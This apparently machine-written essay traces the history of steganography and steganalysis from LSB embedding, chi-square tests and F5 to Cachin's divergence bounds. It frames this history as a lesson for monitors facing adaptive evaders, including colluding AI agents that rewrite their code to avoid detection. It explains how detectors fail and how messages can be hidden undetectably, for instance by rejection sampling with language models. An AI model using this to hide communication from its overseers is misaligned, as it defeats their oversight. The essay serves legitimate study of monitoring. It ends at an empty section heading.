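# Statistical monitors against adaptive evaders: what the history of steganalysis shows

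## The contest between hider and detector and how it is scored

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside data that looks ordinary, such as a photograph, a sound file or a paragraph of text. Steganalysis is the attempt to detect the presence of such messages, usually by statistics. Unlike encryption, which conceals the content of a message, steganography conceals that there is a message at all, so the hider has failed once an observer has good grounds for suspicion, even if the observer never reads the message. Since the late 1990s researchers have improved both hiding and detection, largely in response to one another. Their work bears on whether a monitor that judges outputs by their statistics can stay ahead of an evader who learns what the monitor looks for.

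In steganography, both hiders and detectors publish their methods, unlike spammers and fraudsters, who face similar monitors. Some researchers release hiding programs, others release detectors with error rates, and theorists have proved limits on what either side can achieve. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Digital Image Steganography and Steganalysis*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) review two decades of this work on images, from hand-designed statistics to deep neural networks, and they still see serious obstacles to putting the theory into practice.

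Researchers have begun to apply the vocabulary of steganalysis to AI agents. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) treats secret coordination among agents that belong to different organisations as a steganalysis problem. The monitor cannot inspect the other parties' models and sees only messages, tool calls and timing, while the colluding agents keep rewriting their code to evade the detector. The paper's results are placeholders for an experiment still to come, so it frames the problem but does not yet provide evidence about which side would win.

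### The prisoners' problem

The standard set-up dates from 1983, when the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners in separate cells who want to plan an escape. The warden lets them write to each other if he can read everything. If he finds a sign of secret communication, he cuts the channel and puts both in solitary confinement, so they must hide their plans in letters that look harmless. Simmons's warden carries the letters because he hopes to slip in a forgery that one prisoner will take as genuine. Most later work omits the forgery but still has the warden read the letters.

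An ordinary object that carries nothing hidden is a cover; one that carries a hidden message is a stego object. In the notation of *Distribution-Preserving Steganography Based on Text-to-Speech Generative Models* (2018), an embedding function takes a cover c, a secret key k and a message m, and returns a stego object s:

Emb(c, k, m) = s

The recipient, who shares the key with the sender, applies a matching extraction function to s and gets m back. The recipient does not need the original cover, and a careful sender destroys it, because anyone who had both versions could compare them.

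The payload is the amount of hidden data. For uncompressed images, researchers measure it in bits per pixel (bpp). At 0.4 bpp, a greyscale picture of 512 by 512 pixels carries about 105,000 hidden bits, or 13 kilobytes. A JPEG file stores coefficients instead of pixels. These numbers give the strength of various wave patterns in each block of 8 by 8 pixels, and compression rounds many of them to zero. For JPEGs, researchers usually measure the payload in bits per non-zero AC coefficient (bpnzAC), where "AC" covers every coefficient except the one for the block's average brightness.

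*Perfectly Secure Steganography* distinguishes two kinds of warden. A passive warden tests each object and either forwards it unchanged or stops the transmission. An active warden also alters what he forwards, within limits that keep it close to the version the sender submitted, and he can do this without detecting anything. Wartime censors did so when they reworded letters, and *Steganography using the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol (XMPP)* (2013) repeats the legend of one such letter, which drew the reply "Is father dead or deceased?" Most of the research and most of this history concern the passive warden, because only a warden who has to decide has an error rate.

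The usual assumption about what the warden knows comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has everything except the key. Anderson and Petitcolas apply this rule to steganography in *On the limits of steganography* (1998), assuming that the warden knows the hiding mechanism and that security rests on the shared key alone. *Steganography Security* (2018) states the rule more broadly, allowing any fact about the system except the key to reach the attacker. An old story shows why the rule is needed. A general tattooed a message on a slave's shaved head and sent him off once the hair had grown back. This method works only until the guards hear of it, because they can then shave every traveller's head.

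Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the warden has the hiding program, so he can run it himself. He can collect thousands of covers and embed random messages in copies of them under random keys, which gives him as many labelled examples as he wants, with and without hidden messages. Nearly every modern detector depends on this ability. He still cannot extract the hider's message without the key.

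This assumption is prudent for judging a hiding method, because a method that survives an informed warden should also survive an ignorant one. But it favors detectors, since a real monitor may never have seen the evader's method. Ghanem therefore asks for a detector that assumes no known encoding, arguing that a competent adversary would not reuse one.

### From a score to a verdict

Most detectors since the mid-2000s are trained classifiers. The developer, or a neural network, reduces each training object to a list of numbers. Pevný and Ker (2015), in *Towards dependable steganalysis*, used 22,510 numbers for each image. The developer adjusts the classifier's weights until its output, a single number called the score, tends to be higher for stego objects than for covers.

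The two groups of scores almost always overlap, so somebody has to pick a threshold above which the verdict is "stego". Wherever it lies, there are two ways to be wrong. The false-alarm rate, P_FA, is the share of covers that the detector flags. The missed-detection rate, P_MD, is the share of stego objects that it passes. Raising the threshold lowers P_FA and raises P_MD. Research papers usually compress the pair into one number, the detection error:

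P_E = the minimum, over all thresholds t, of ½ [P_FA(t) + P_MD(t)]

A P_E of 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing, and 0 means it makes no errors. When covers and stego objects are equally common, 1 − P_E is the share of correct verdicts.

Some papers instead report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen stego object scores above a randomly chosen cover, so an AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Other papers fix the false-alarm rate, for example at 5% or 1%, and report the share of stego objects caught. Pevný and Ker report FP-50, the false-alarm rate when the threshold is set so that the detector catches half the stego objects.

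To fix a false-alarm rate in advance, the monitor scores a large batch of objects known to be innocent and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share scores above it. Ghanem does this for false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%. The rate holds only as long as later innocent objects resemble the calibration batch.

A recent study outside steganography shows how much a detector's false-alarm rate can depend on its threshold. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran twelve detectors of AI-generated images on real smartphone photographs, up to 9,115 for each detector. Several detectors flagged at most 11% of the photographs when their thresholds were fitted on images from older generators, but between 17% and 91% when the thresholds were refitted by the same rule on recent AI images. One went from 0.2% to 39.1%. Only the thresholds differed between the two runs. At a 5% false-alarm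 rate, the best of the twelve detectors caught 13.5% of the AI images in the recent benchmark.

### When hidden messages are rare

P_E weights the two errors equally, as if half of all objects carried a message, which is true of hardly any real stream. Suppose a monitor screens 1,000,000 objects, of which 100 are stego, using a detector with 5% false alarms and 10% misses. The detector's P_E is 0.075, a respectable figure, and it catches 90 of the 100 stego objects. But it also flags 5% of the 999,900 covers, about 50,000 objects, so fewer than one flag in 500 is correct.

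In general, if a share π of objects is stego, and the detector catches a share D of those and flags a share F of the covers, then

share of flags that are right = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

When π is one in ten thousand, improving D hardly matters, because even a detector that missed nothing would produce only ten more correct flags, alongside 50,000 wrong ones. For half the flags to be right, F would have to fall from 5% to about 1 in 11,000.

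Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the same arithmetic to software that watches computer logs for break-ins. Suppose there are a million log records a day and two attacks, each touching ten records. If a detector caught every attack and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson also cited studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting a device long before its alarms are that unreliable. Security writers have long noted that the best time for a burglar to test an alarm is during normal working hours, when the guards expect false alarms.

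After newspapers reported that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on auction sites, Provos and Honeyman downloaded more than two million images linked to eBay auctions (*Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, 2001). They ran the images through Stegdetect, their tool for spotting the output of three popular hiding programs, and it flagged about 17,000. A flag meant only that an image probably held a hidden message, so they tried to open the flagged files by guessing passwords from a dictionary. Testing 300 images against some 577,000 words took ten days on one computer, so they spread the work over sixty machines. They finished testing the 15,000 images that seemed to come from one of the programs, JPHide. The guessing recovered the test messages they had planted to check the system, but no genuine ones.

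Provos and Honeyman offered three explanations for finding no hidden messages: hardly anyone was using steganography on the internet, the users had programs that Stegdetect could not spot, or they all had strong passwords. They thought the first most likely, because an earlier study had found that nearly a quarter of passwords could be guessed, so the search should have turned up at least a few careless users. The inference is reasonable for the three programs they looked for, but it is weak evidence about a careful hider with a private one. It also means that the opponents in this history are mostly other researchers. Khalind, Hernandez-Castro and Aziz later ran Stegdetect over some 65,000 ordinary images and found its false-alarm rate generally high (*A study on the false positive ratio of Stegdetect*, 2013).

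A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the worked example, it raises the odds that an object is stego about eighteenfold, and a monitor could tolerate the false alarms if it had a quick and reliable second check. The eBay search had a second check, but it took a lot of computation and failed against any good password.

The alternative is to build the detector for rare targets from the start. Pevný and Ker did this with Flickr photographs, testing on about 4 million covers and 400,000 stego images. They trained one detector in the usual way and designed another to penalise false alarms far more than misses. The table applies their measured error rates to the stream of a million objects, 100 of them stego.

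| Detector | False alarms | Misses | Average of the two | Stego caught | Covers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5% | 10% | 0.075 | 90 | about 50,000 | 1 in 556 |
| Pevný and Ker, usual design | 0.91% | 0.13% | 0.005 | nearly 100 | about 9,070 | 1 in 92 |
| Pevný and Ker, redesigned | 0.0056% | 51% | 0.256 | 49 | 56 | nearly 1 in 2 |

The redesigned detector's average error is about fifty times worse than the usual one's, but an investigator would much prefer it. The target was easy, though. Pevný and Ker describe it as "lousy, very high-bit rate, steganography", with half a bit per non-zero coefficient. The rate of one false alarm in 18,000 is also well short of their goal of one in a million. More recently, Levecque, Klein and colleagues have worked on a related problem, detection with a very small false-alarm rate that the analyst can set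 in advance and rely on, though only for JPEG images at the highest quality setting.

### What decides a round, and what counts as winning

Published error rates in this field run from near zero to near one half, sometimes for the same hiding method. Much of the spread comes down to three conditions:

- who knows the cover source, the process that produces the innocent objects;
- who knows the other side's method;
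- who moves last.

Both the hider and the monitor need to know the statistics of the cover source. Without knowing what innocent objects look like, the monitor may raise false alarms. In an early case, Stegdetect raised none on some 1,500 photographs from a single digital camera, but then flagged around 1% of the pictures on eBay, many of them of much lower quality. Researchers now call this gap between training and use cover-source mismatch. The hider needs the same knowledge to evade detection, because a detector could not distinguish stego objects from covers if their statistics matched exactly.

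Kerckhoffs's principle implies that the monitor knows the hider's method, but it does not specify what the hider knows about the detector. A hider who has a copy of the detector, or can query it freely, can test each object before sending it and discard any that are flagged. How long this advantage lasts depends on the order of moves. The hider moves last when a detector trained on last year's hiding method is tested on this year's, but the monitor moves last if the detector is retrained on examples of the new method. This difference alone can lead two papers to report opposite results, both of them correct. Ghanem proposes letting the two sides adapt in turn and reporting the whole course of the contest.

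"Winning" is also ambiguous. It can mean judging a single object correctly, which P_E measures and most of the literature reports, or limiting how much hidden data gets through over months or years. A monitor can misjudge every individual object and still limit the total, because each object may contain a faint trace of hidden data and the monitor can pool the evidence from one sender. Under the square root law, an imperfect hider's safe payload grows only with the square root of the amount of cover material.

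For someone who has to act on the alarms, a detector succeeds if its alarms are worth investigating at realistic base rates. A low P_E does not guarantee this. Pevný and Ker's usual detector classifies single images correctly more than 99% of the time, but if only one image in ten thousand carried a message, 91 of every 92 images it flagged would be innocent.

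## Simple hiding methods and the tests that caught them, 1998 to 2005

Many hiding programs of the late 1990s wrote their messages into the least significant bit (LSB) of each number in a file. An uncompressed greyscale picture stores each pixel as a brightness value from 0 to 255, and the last binary digit of that value determines whether it is even or odd. Changing this digit makes the pixel one step brighter or darker, which is too little to see. LSB replacement overwrites these digits with the bits of an encrypted message, which the recipient then reads back.

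The least significant bits (LSBs) of pixel values seemed a safe place to hide a message because they look random. Any cover needs some unpredictability. *Principles of Modern Steganography and Steganalysis* points out that the digits of pi would make a bad cover because the warden could check them. Sensor noise makes a photograph unpredictable, but LSB replacement does not behave like sensor noise.

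A pixel with the value 100 stays at 100 if the next message bit is 0 and becomes 101 if the bit is 1. A pixel at 101 either stays there or drops to 100. Even values never go down and odd values never go up, so 100 and 101 form a closed pair, as do 102 and 103, and so on up the scale. In an untouched photograph, one member of a pair is often clearly more common than the other. An encrypted message has about as many ones as zeros, so writing it into every pixel makes the two members about equally common.

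### The chi-square test

Westfeld and Pfitzmann (2000), in *Attacks on Steganographic Systems*, built a test on this evening-out. The monitor does not need the original picture, because embedding leaves the total of each pair unchanged. He halves that total to get e, the count he would expect for the even value in a picture filled with hidden data, and measures how far the real counts lie from it:

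χ² = Σ (n_even − e)² / e, where e = ½ (n_even + n_odd)

The table works this out for an invented picture of 800 pixels with only eight brightness values.

| Pair of values | e | Counts in the cover | Contribution to χ² | Counts after embedding | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 101 | 100 | 120 and 80 | 4.00 | 107 and 93 | 0.49 |
| 102 and 103 | 80 | 50 and 110 | 11.25 | 75 and 85 | 0.31 |
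| 104 and 105 | 120 | 90 and 150 | 7.50 | 126 and 114 | 0.30 |
| 106 and 107 | 100 | 140 and 60 | 16.00 | 92 and 108 | 0.64 |
| Sum | | | 38.75 | | 1.74 |

The monitor then looks up p, the probability of a sum at least this large if the pairs had been evened out. With four pairs (three degrees of freedom), p is about 0.00000002 for the cover and 0.63 for the stego picture. A high p therefore indicates hidden data, and in a real greyscale picture, which has up to 128 pairs, p is close to 1 when every pixel carries a message bit.

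The test weakens as soon as the hider uses fewer pixels. If the program scatters its message over a random half of the picture, each pair moves only halfway towards equality. The sum in the example is then about 9.7 and p is 0.02, so the monitor would probably let the picture through. In large pictures the cut-off is abrupt. In *Detecting Low Embedding Rates*, Westfeld (2003) filled a colour photograph to different degrees. When the message took up 95% of the capacity, p was 69%, but at 94% it was less than 2%. He improved detection by merging the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one number before counting, so that even a thinly spread message would put about one bit into each number. With his best formula, p was 76% when the message used a third of the capacity, but only 1% when it used a tenth.

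### Estimating how much is hidden

Two later methods made scattering much less useful and also estimated the size of the payload. Both compare pixels with their neighbours, which the chi-square test ignores.

In RS analysis, which dates from 2001, the monitor divides the picture into small groups of pixels, for instance four in a row, and measures each group's roughness by adding up the differences between adjacent pixels. He then flips the last bit of some pixels in the group and measures again. Groups that become rougher are called regular and those that become smoother are called singular, hence the initials. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so flipping bits usually adds roughness and regular groups outnumber singular ones.

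The monitor repeats the count with a shifted flip, which swaps 99 with 100 and 101 with 102. The two kinds of flip give nearly the same surplus of regular groups in a cover, but not in a stego picture, because the hider has already applied the ordinary flip to many pixels. Applying it again undoes some of the damage, so the surplus shrinks as the payload grows and vanishes when every pixel carries a bit, while the surplus under the shifted flip grows. The monitor then flips the last bit of every pixel, measures both surpluses again, and solves a quadratic equation for the payload. A closely related method, sample pairs analysis, typically estimated the share of pixels in use to within two or three percentage points.

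The weighted stego-image method, from 2004, reaches an estimate by simpler algebra. Let s be a pixel's value, ŝ a prediction of it from its neighbours, and s′ the value with its last bit flipped. Over N pixels, the estimated payload in bits per pixel is

q = (2/N) Σ (s − ŝ)(s − s′)

The second factor is +1 for odd values and −1 for even ones. For a pixel the hider left alone, the prediction error is about as likely to be positive as negative, so the products average out near zero. If he changed the pixel, its original value was s′, so on average the prediction will be near s′ and the product near 1. A payload of q bits per pixel changes a fraction q/2 of the pixels, because half of the pixels that carry a bit already have the right last bit. Doubling the average product therefore gives q. In *Steganalysis of StegoStorage Library*, Gulášová and Jókay (2016) still used a modified version of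 this method, along with RS analysis, against a program that hides files across a folder of JPEG images.

### Adding or subtracting at random

All these tests depend on even values going up and odd values going down. A hider can remove that asymmetry with a small change to the program, called LSB matching. When a pixel has the wrong last bit, the program adds or subtracts 1 at random, so 100 becomes 99 as often as 101. (The extremes, 0 and 255, can move only one way.) The recipient still reads the last bits, the payload is the same, and the program changes the same number of pixels by the same amount.

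There are no longer closed pairs, so the chi-square test has nothing to measure. In the weighted stego-image formula, a changed pixel now contributes +1 or −1 with equal chance, so the estimate stays near zero however long the message is. The remaining trace is faint extra noise, which slightly smooths the histogram (the counts of all brightness values). Detecting it requires knowing how noisy the picture was before the message was hidden, and that varies widely among cameras and scanners.

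Westfeld tested Hide, a program that worked this way and that he knew to be immune to his chi-square test. He detected it by counting similar colours in a colour picture. Every colour is a triple of red, green and blue values, so it has 26 neighbours that differ from it by at most 1 in each value. Random steps of 1 in the three channels turn a single colour into several neighbouring ones, which increases the number of neighbours present in the picture. Greyscale pictures have no colour triples to compare, so researchers used broader statistics of the noise. Holotyak, Fridrich and Voloshynovskiy estimated the hidden signal with wavelets, which separate fine detail from coarse, and classified pictures by statistics of the estimate. They reported reliable detection of several methods, including LSB matching. Unlike the simple pair tests, though, a trained classifier of this kind depends on having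 suitable covers to learn from.

The hider's choice of cover could also give him away. Westfeld mentions a technique by Fridrich and others for uncompressed covers that had previously been stored as JPEGs. JPEG compression leaves a regular structure in each block of 8 by 8 pixels, and changing even a few pixels by 1 can produce a block that no JPEG file would have produced. Fridrich and others advised hiders to avoid covers that had once been JPEGs.

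### JSteg, OutGuess and F5

Most pictures on the internet were JPEGs, and a separate series of programs hid data in their rounded coefficients. JSteg, by Derek Upham, applied LSB replacement to the coefficients in order from the start of the file. It skipped coefficients equal to 0 or 1, so the counts of those two values did not change, but the counts within each of the other pairs became more equal, as they do in pixels.

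JSteg was especially easy to catch because it hid message bits in a fixed order. In Stegdetect, Provos and Honeyman ran the chi-square test on a growing stretch of the file. The value of p stayed high while the stretch contained only message bits and fell once it reached untouched coefficients, so the point where p fell also indicated the message's length. Provos and Honeyman could compare this with the length stored in JSteg's header. On sample photographs, Stegdetect missed about 2% of JSteg files.

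Provos's program OutGuess scattered its changes over the image in an order derived from a password, which defeated a test that always starts at the top. But Provos (2001), in *Defending Against Statistical Steganalysis*, showed how to detect the early version of OutGuess by sliding a fixed-size window across the file and testing each position. Stegdetect used this extended test, though it missed around 60% of the early OutGuess files at a setting chosen to avoid false alarms.

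OutGuess 0.2 corrects the changes that embedding a message makes to the histogram of an image's coefficients. It leaves at least half of the usable coefficients free of message bits and uses some of them for corrections. Whenever embedding turns a 2 into a 3, for example, the program looks for an unused 3 nearby and turns it into a 2. If every correction succeeds, the histogram is identical to that of the cover image, and no test based only on these counts can distinguish the two images.

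How much data this leaves room for follows from the histogram. Suppose the commoner member of a pair occurs f times and the rarer one g times, and the message uses a share α of the coefficients. Embedding moves a net α(f − g)/2 coefficients from the commoner value to the rarer. To move them back, the program needs that many unused coefficients with the rarer value, of which there are (1 − α)g. The corrections therefore fit only if

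α ≤ 2g / (f + g)

With 3,000 coefficients of one value and 1,000 of the other, the limit is half. Provos tested the program on 54 photographs averaging about 46,000 usable coefficients each, hiding a chapter of Lewis Carroll that compressed to about 14,700 bits. The extended chi-square test no longer reacted to a corrected image. In February 2001 he announced on his download page, *OutGuess and Stegdetect downloads*, that no known test based on frequency counts could detect the new version, which was accurate but did not cover other kinds of tests.

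F5, which Westfeld introduced later in 2001, changed the embedding operation instead of repairing its effects. When a coefficient has the wrong bit, F5 moves it one step towards zero, so 3 becomes 2 and −3 becomes −2. Values no longer swap within pairs. The counts still fall smoothly on both sides of zero, as in an ordinary JPEG, so the chi-square test doesn't detect the hidden message.

F5 also made fewer changes, by a technique called matrix encoding. Take three coefficients with last bits a, b and c, and let the two message bits be the parity of a and c and the parity of b and c. If only the first parity is wrong, the program changes a. If only the second is wrong it changes b, and if both are wrong it changes c. One change at most is enough for two message bits, and on average F5 needs three changes for every eight bits, where plain replacement needs four. (It loses part of this saving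 when a 1 or −1 becomes 0. The recipient skips zeros, so the program has to embed those bits again.)

### Calibration

Moving coefficients towards zero leaves too many zeros and too few large coefficients. This is hard to detect from a single file, because a picture of a smooth sky has a similar histogram even without a hidden message. A monitor therefore needs information about what that particular picture looked like before embedding.

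Fridrich, Goljan and Hogea (2003), in *Steganalysis of JPEG Images*, found a way to estimate the cover's histogram from the suspect file. The method became known as calibration. The monitor decompresses the file, cuts off a few rows or columns, usually four, and compresses the result again with the same settings. The picture has hardly changed, but the grid of blocks now falls in different places. Each new block mixes parts of several old ones, which largely wipes out the pattern left by the message, so the new histogram is close to the cover's.

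With that estimate in hand, the attack on F5 is short. Let h(d) be the number of coefficients in the cover with absolute value d, and β the share of non-zero coefficients that F5 changed. The stego file then has, on average,

H(0) = h(0) + β h(1), and H(d) = (1 − β) h(d) + β h(d + 1) for larger d

If a cover has 5,000 zeros, 1,000 coefficients of size 1 and 400 of size 2, and F5 changes a tenth of the non-zero ones, the stego file has 5,100 zeros and 940 coefficients of size 1. The monitor estimates the cover's counts from the cropped copy, compares them with the counts in the suspect file, and finds the fraction of changed coefficients that best explains the difference. A fraction clearly above zero indicates hidden data and can be used to estimate the message length. The estimate of the cover's counts can be wrong if the cover was itself a JPEG saved at a different quality, because cropping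 also erases the marks of the first compression. The attack then needs a correction.

The same group broke OutGuess 0.2 by measuring how sharply brightness jumps at the borders between blocks. Embedding increases these jumps because it changes coefficients in one block without regard to the next. OutGuess could preserve the histogram perfectly, but every correction it made to do so increased the jumps further. To detect a message, the monitor embeds a new one of maximum length in the suspect picture and measures how much the jumps grow. They grow a lot in a clean picture but less in one that already carries a message, because some of the new changes cancel old ones. The monitor again uses a cropped and recompressed copy as the baseline.

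In 2004 Fridrich generalized calibration. She computed a range of statistics of the coefficients, separately and jointly, on both the suspect file and its cropped copy, and trained a linear classifier on the differences. A new hiding program could no longer avoid detection by restoring only the statistic that had exposed the previous program. She then used the classifier as a benchmark to compare JPEG hiding methods.

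### Looking for hidden messages on the internet

Researchers ran most of these tests on pictures they had prepared themselves. Provos and Honeyman's search of eBay pictures was the period's main attempt to find messages that other people had hidden, and it found none.

Most of Stegdetect's roughly 17,000 flags were for JPHide, which uses a fixed table to decide which coefficients to change. Stegdetect attributed about 1% of the two million images to JPHide, 0.1% to the early version of OutGuess, and 0.003% to JSteg. Provos and Honeyman believed nearly all of these were false alarms. Drawings could set off the JSteg test, and plain backgrounds often set off the OutGuess test.

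Checking a flagged image required a way to recognise the right password. JPHide's older version stores a 40-bit value that it computes from the picture and the password. A wrong guess matches it by chance about once in a trillion tries, so a match was practically conclusive. The early OutGuess stores little besides the message length that a guesser could check. With a large dictionary, the cracking program found candidate passwords for every image, so those flags remained unresolved.

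*Stegdetect 0.4 released and results from USENET search available* (Provos, 2001) described a second search within months, this time of one million images from an archive of USENET, a system of public discussion groups. Stegdetect flagged about 20,000 of them. Provos tried to guess the passwords for those that appeared to use JSteg or JPHide, using a larger dictionary of 1.8 million words and phrases, and again found no hidden messages.

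Because the search found no hidden messages, the two million eBay images probably contained fewer than thirty made with JPHide. In the paper's tests, Stegdetect missed between 15% and 60% of JPHide files. If it missed 60%, and a quarter of the passwords were guessable, as in the password study that the paper cites, the search would have recovered one JPHide message in ten. At that rate, it would have missed all of thirty messages only about once in twenty searches. This estimate assumes that people who used JPHide chose passwords as carelessly as other computer users, and that Stegdetect worked as well on low-quality auction pictures as on the paper's test images.

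That conclusion does not even cover every published program. Stegdetect's tests could not detect OutGuess 0.2, and the version used on eBay images did not test for F5.

### When corrections made detection easier

OutGuess's corrections worked against the test they were meant for, but other corrections made the distortion worse. Provos reports that his first attempt preserved only the overall balance of zeros and ones among the last bits. Whenever embedding turned a 0 into a 1, the program turned a nearby 1 into a 0, without checking which coefficients the bits belonged to. This preserved the balance but brought the counts of neighbouring values even closer together than embedding without any correction had, and the extended chi-square test still detected the images.

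MP3Stego hides bits in a music file as it compresses the recording, by making the length of each compressed block even or odd. If a block has the wrong parity, the program compresses it more coarsely until the parity is right, which leaves the block shorter than necessary. The encoder's rate control then gives later blocks extra room, so the finished file has the same size and average block length as a clean one, but its block lengths vary more. Westfeld used this variance to separate the clean and stego versions of 25 tracks perfectly, even when the message was empty and the program wrote only 28 bytes of its own. He chose the dividing line after seeing the data, so the perfect score somewhat overstates the test's accuracy.

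Franz's method for hiding messages in uncompressed pictures first checked each pair of neighbouring brightness values, such as 100 and 101. It skipped the pair if the positions of the two values in the picture depended on each other, since overwriting would have erased that pattern. In the remaining pairs, it adjusted the message so that its zeros and ones had the same proportions as the last bits they replaced. This preserved the histogram, so the chi-square test failed to detect the message.

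Böhme and Westfeld (2004), in *Exploiting Preserved Statistics for Steganalysis*, used the statistics that the method preserves to detect it. The recipient has to work out from the stego picture which pairs of pixel values the sender skipped, so a monitor can do the same. In an untouched picture, darker pixels tend to sit next to darker pixels, so the pixels around a 100 are on average slightly darker than those around a 101. Embedding shuffles the two values at random and destroys this difference. The monitor tests for the difference in every pair that the method would have used and counts the pairs where it is missing.

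Böhme and Westfeld tried this on 100 small greyscale photographs. The chi-square test flagged 8 of the stego pictures made with Franz's method, no more than it flagged among the untouched originals. The new test flagged all 100, with 6 false alarms. When they hid the same amount of data by plain LSB replacement, the chi-square test caught 78. With the right test, Franz's more careful method was therefore easier to detect than LSB replacement. The comparison is slightly unfair to Franz's method, because RS analysis was already available in 2004 and might well have caught more of the LSB messages than the chi-square test did.

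By 2005 the case against preserving a few chosen statistics was strong. Provos had warned in 2001 that an image might have statistical properties unknown to the hider and that corrections could disturb them, so he tried to keep corrections few. Westfeld argued that the designer of a hiding program cannot be sure it is secure if an attacker has a better model of the cover. A hider who restores the histogram must also preserve block borders, relations between neighbouring pixels and any other property that somebody may later measure, while the monitor needs only one that the hider has missed. Later hiders tried to preserve thousands of statistics at once. LSB matching, which makes no corrections, held up better in greyscale pictures than most of the simple methods.

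## What theory says can be hidden, 1998 to 2009

By 2005 detectors had broken most published hiding programs, but each break showed only that one program failed one test. Theorists had begun in 1998 to study whether any method could withstand every test. Their answer depends mainly on how well the hider knows the cover source.

### A limit on every detector

The cryptographer Christian Cachin described the warden's task as a choice between two hypotheses. Either the object came from the distribution of covers, P_C, or it came from the distribution of stego objects, P_S. He measured the gap between them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

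D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) ln [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

The sum runs over every possible object x. D is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Cachin calls a hiding method perfectly secure if D is zero, and ε-secure if D is at most ε.

For example, if one coin is fair and another lands heads 60% of the time, D for a single toss is ½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02.

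KL divergence is useful here because no processing of the data can increase it. A detector, however elaborate, only turns an object into a verdict, so its verdicts on covers and on stego objects can't be further apart than the objects themselves. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit on the detection error:

P_E ≥ ½ (1 − √(D/2))

If D is 0.02, the square-root term is 0.1 and P_E is at least 0.45. The coins come very close to this limit. The best rule is to answer "biased" whenever the coin lands heads. This rule is wrong for 50% of the fair tosses and 40% of the biased ones, an average of 0.45. The limit also applies to detectors that nobody has invented yet, which no experiment could establish.

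A monitor who must keep false alarms rare catches even less. If he never flags a cover, he can catch at most a fraction 1 − e^(−D) of the stego objects, which is about 2% when D is 0.02. Accepting false alarms on 1% of covers raises that limit to about 4.4%.

Divergences add up over independent objects, so the divergence between the two coins over a hundred tosses is about 2. Another of Cachin's definitions, meant for long sequences, counts a method as perfectly secure if D divided by the length of the sequence tends to zero. Wang and Moulin object in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that D can keep growing while this average shrinks. For example, if D grows with the square root of the length, the average tends to zero, but the warden's error also tends to zero.

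### Drawing covers until one fits

A hider can make D zero without knowing any statistics of the covers if he can collect as many covers as he likes. Suppose the sender and recipient share a secret function that assigns every photograph a 0 or a 1, apparently at random. To send a 1, the sender takes photographs until the function assigns a 1 to one of them, then sends that photograph unaltered. Anderson and Petitcolas described a similar scheme in 1998 but could not say which properties would make it secure.

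Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, supplied the proof, which they first announced in 2002. Under their definition of security, the warden faces a device that either hides messages or returns ordinary covers. He knows the hiding method, can draw covers of his own, and even chooses the messages. The method is secure if no warden with realistic computing power can tell the two cases apart noticeably better than by guessing. (Cachin's definition allows the warden unlimited computing power.)

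Their simplest method hides one bit. The sender draws a cover and sends it if the secret function gives the right bit. Otherwise he draws a second cover and sends that one, whatever its bit. Take a cover x that turns up with probability P(x) in innocent use. It can go out as an accepted first draw or as the replacement for a rejected one. The function accepts half of all first draws regardless of what they show, so the probability of sending x is

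½ P(x) + ½ P(x) = P(x)

This is exactly the probability in innocent communication. If covers rarely repeat, the recipient reads each bit correctly about three quarters of the time. The sender therefore repeats each bit over several covers, and the recipient takes the majority value.

A second method, called a "rejection sampler", hides w bits in one object. The function now returns w bits, and the sender draws covers until those bits match his message. Each draw succeeds with probability 1 in 2^w, so he needs about 2^w draws, which is 256 for 8 bits and about a million for 20. If he draws the same cover twice, the function returns the same bits, which would distort the frequencies of common covers, so he has to make a fresh random decision for the repeat.

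The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Much of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption, and cryptographers can build the secret function from any one-way function. The proof also assumes that the sender can draw from the cover source. Hopper and colleagues showed that secure hiding is impossible if either condition fails. The source must also be unpredictable, because if the next object is always certain, the sender has no choices in which to hide anything.

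Drawing from the source is harder than it sounds. Where earlier objects influence later ones, the sender needs several alternative continuations of the same history. *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling* illustrates this with pictures of teddy bears sent in small tiles. After the tiles with the ears have gone out, the sender needs many different noses that all belong to those ears. A camera can't supply them. A person asked to write many independent replies to one letter would probably fail as well, and Hopper and colleagues warn that a real warden would exploit such lapses. They call the sampler the weakest point of their constructions. (Language models, which can continue the same text any number of times, later made suitable sources much easier to find.)

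Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, showed that if a hider knows nothing about the source except how unpredictable it is, the number of draws he needs per object grows exponentially with the number of bits each object carries. Suppose he makes N draws and sends l of them, each carrying w bits. He can pick the l objects from his draws in fewer than (Ne/l)^l ways, where e is about 2.718, but there are 2^(lw) possible messages. To send most of them, he needs N to be at least about l × 2^w / e. He can't get by with fewer draws by making up objects, because he might make up one that the source never produces. For methods that are both secure and reliable, the proved minimum approaches 2^w/(2e) draws per object, or about 47 for 8 bits and 193,000 for 20. The best known method of this kind uses 2^w draws per object, which is within a factor of about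 5.4 of the optimum.

The hider needs fewer draws by spreading the message over many objects. A 1,000-bit message takes 125 objects and about 32,000 draws at 8 bits per object, or 50 objects and about 52 million draws at 20 bits per object. Hiding 13 kilobytes in a single photograph this way is infeasible. The rejection sampler proves that undetectable hiding is possible, but only at payloads far below those of the programs that detectors had been breaking. The lower bound does not apply to a hider who knows the source's probabilities and can use them.

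### The square root law

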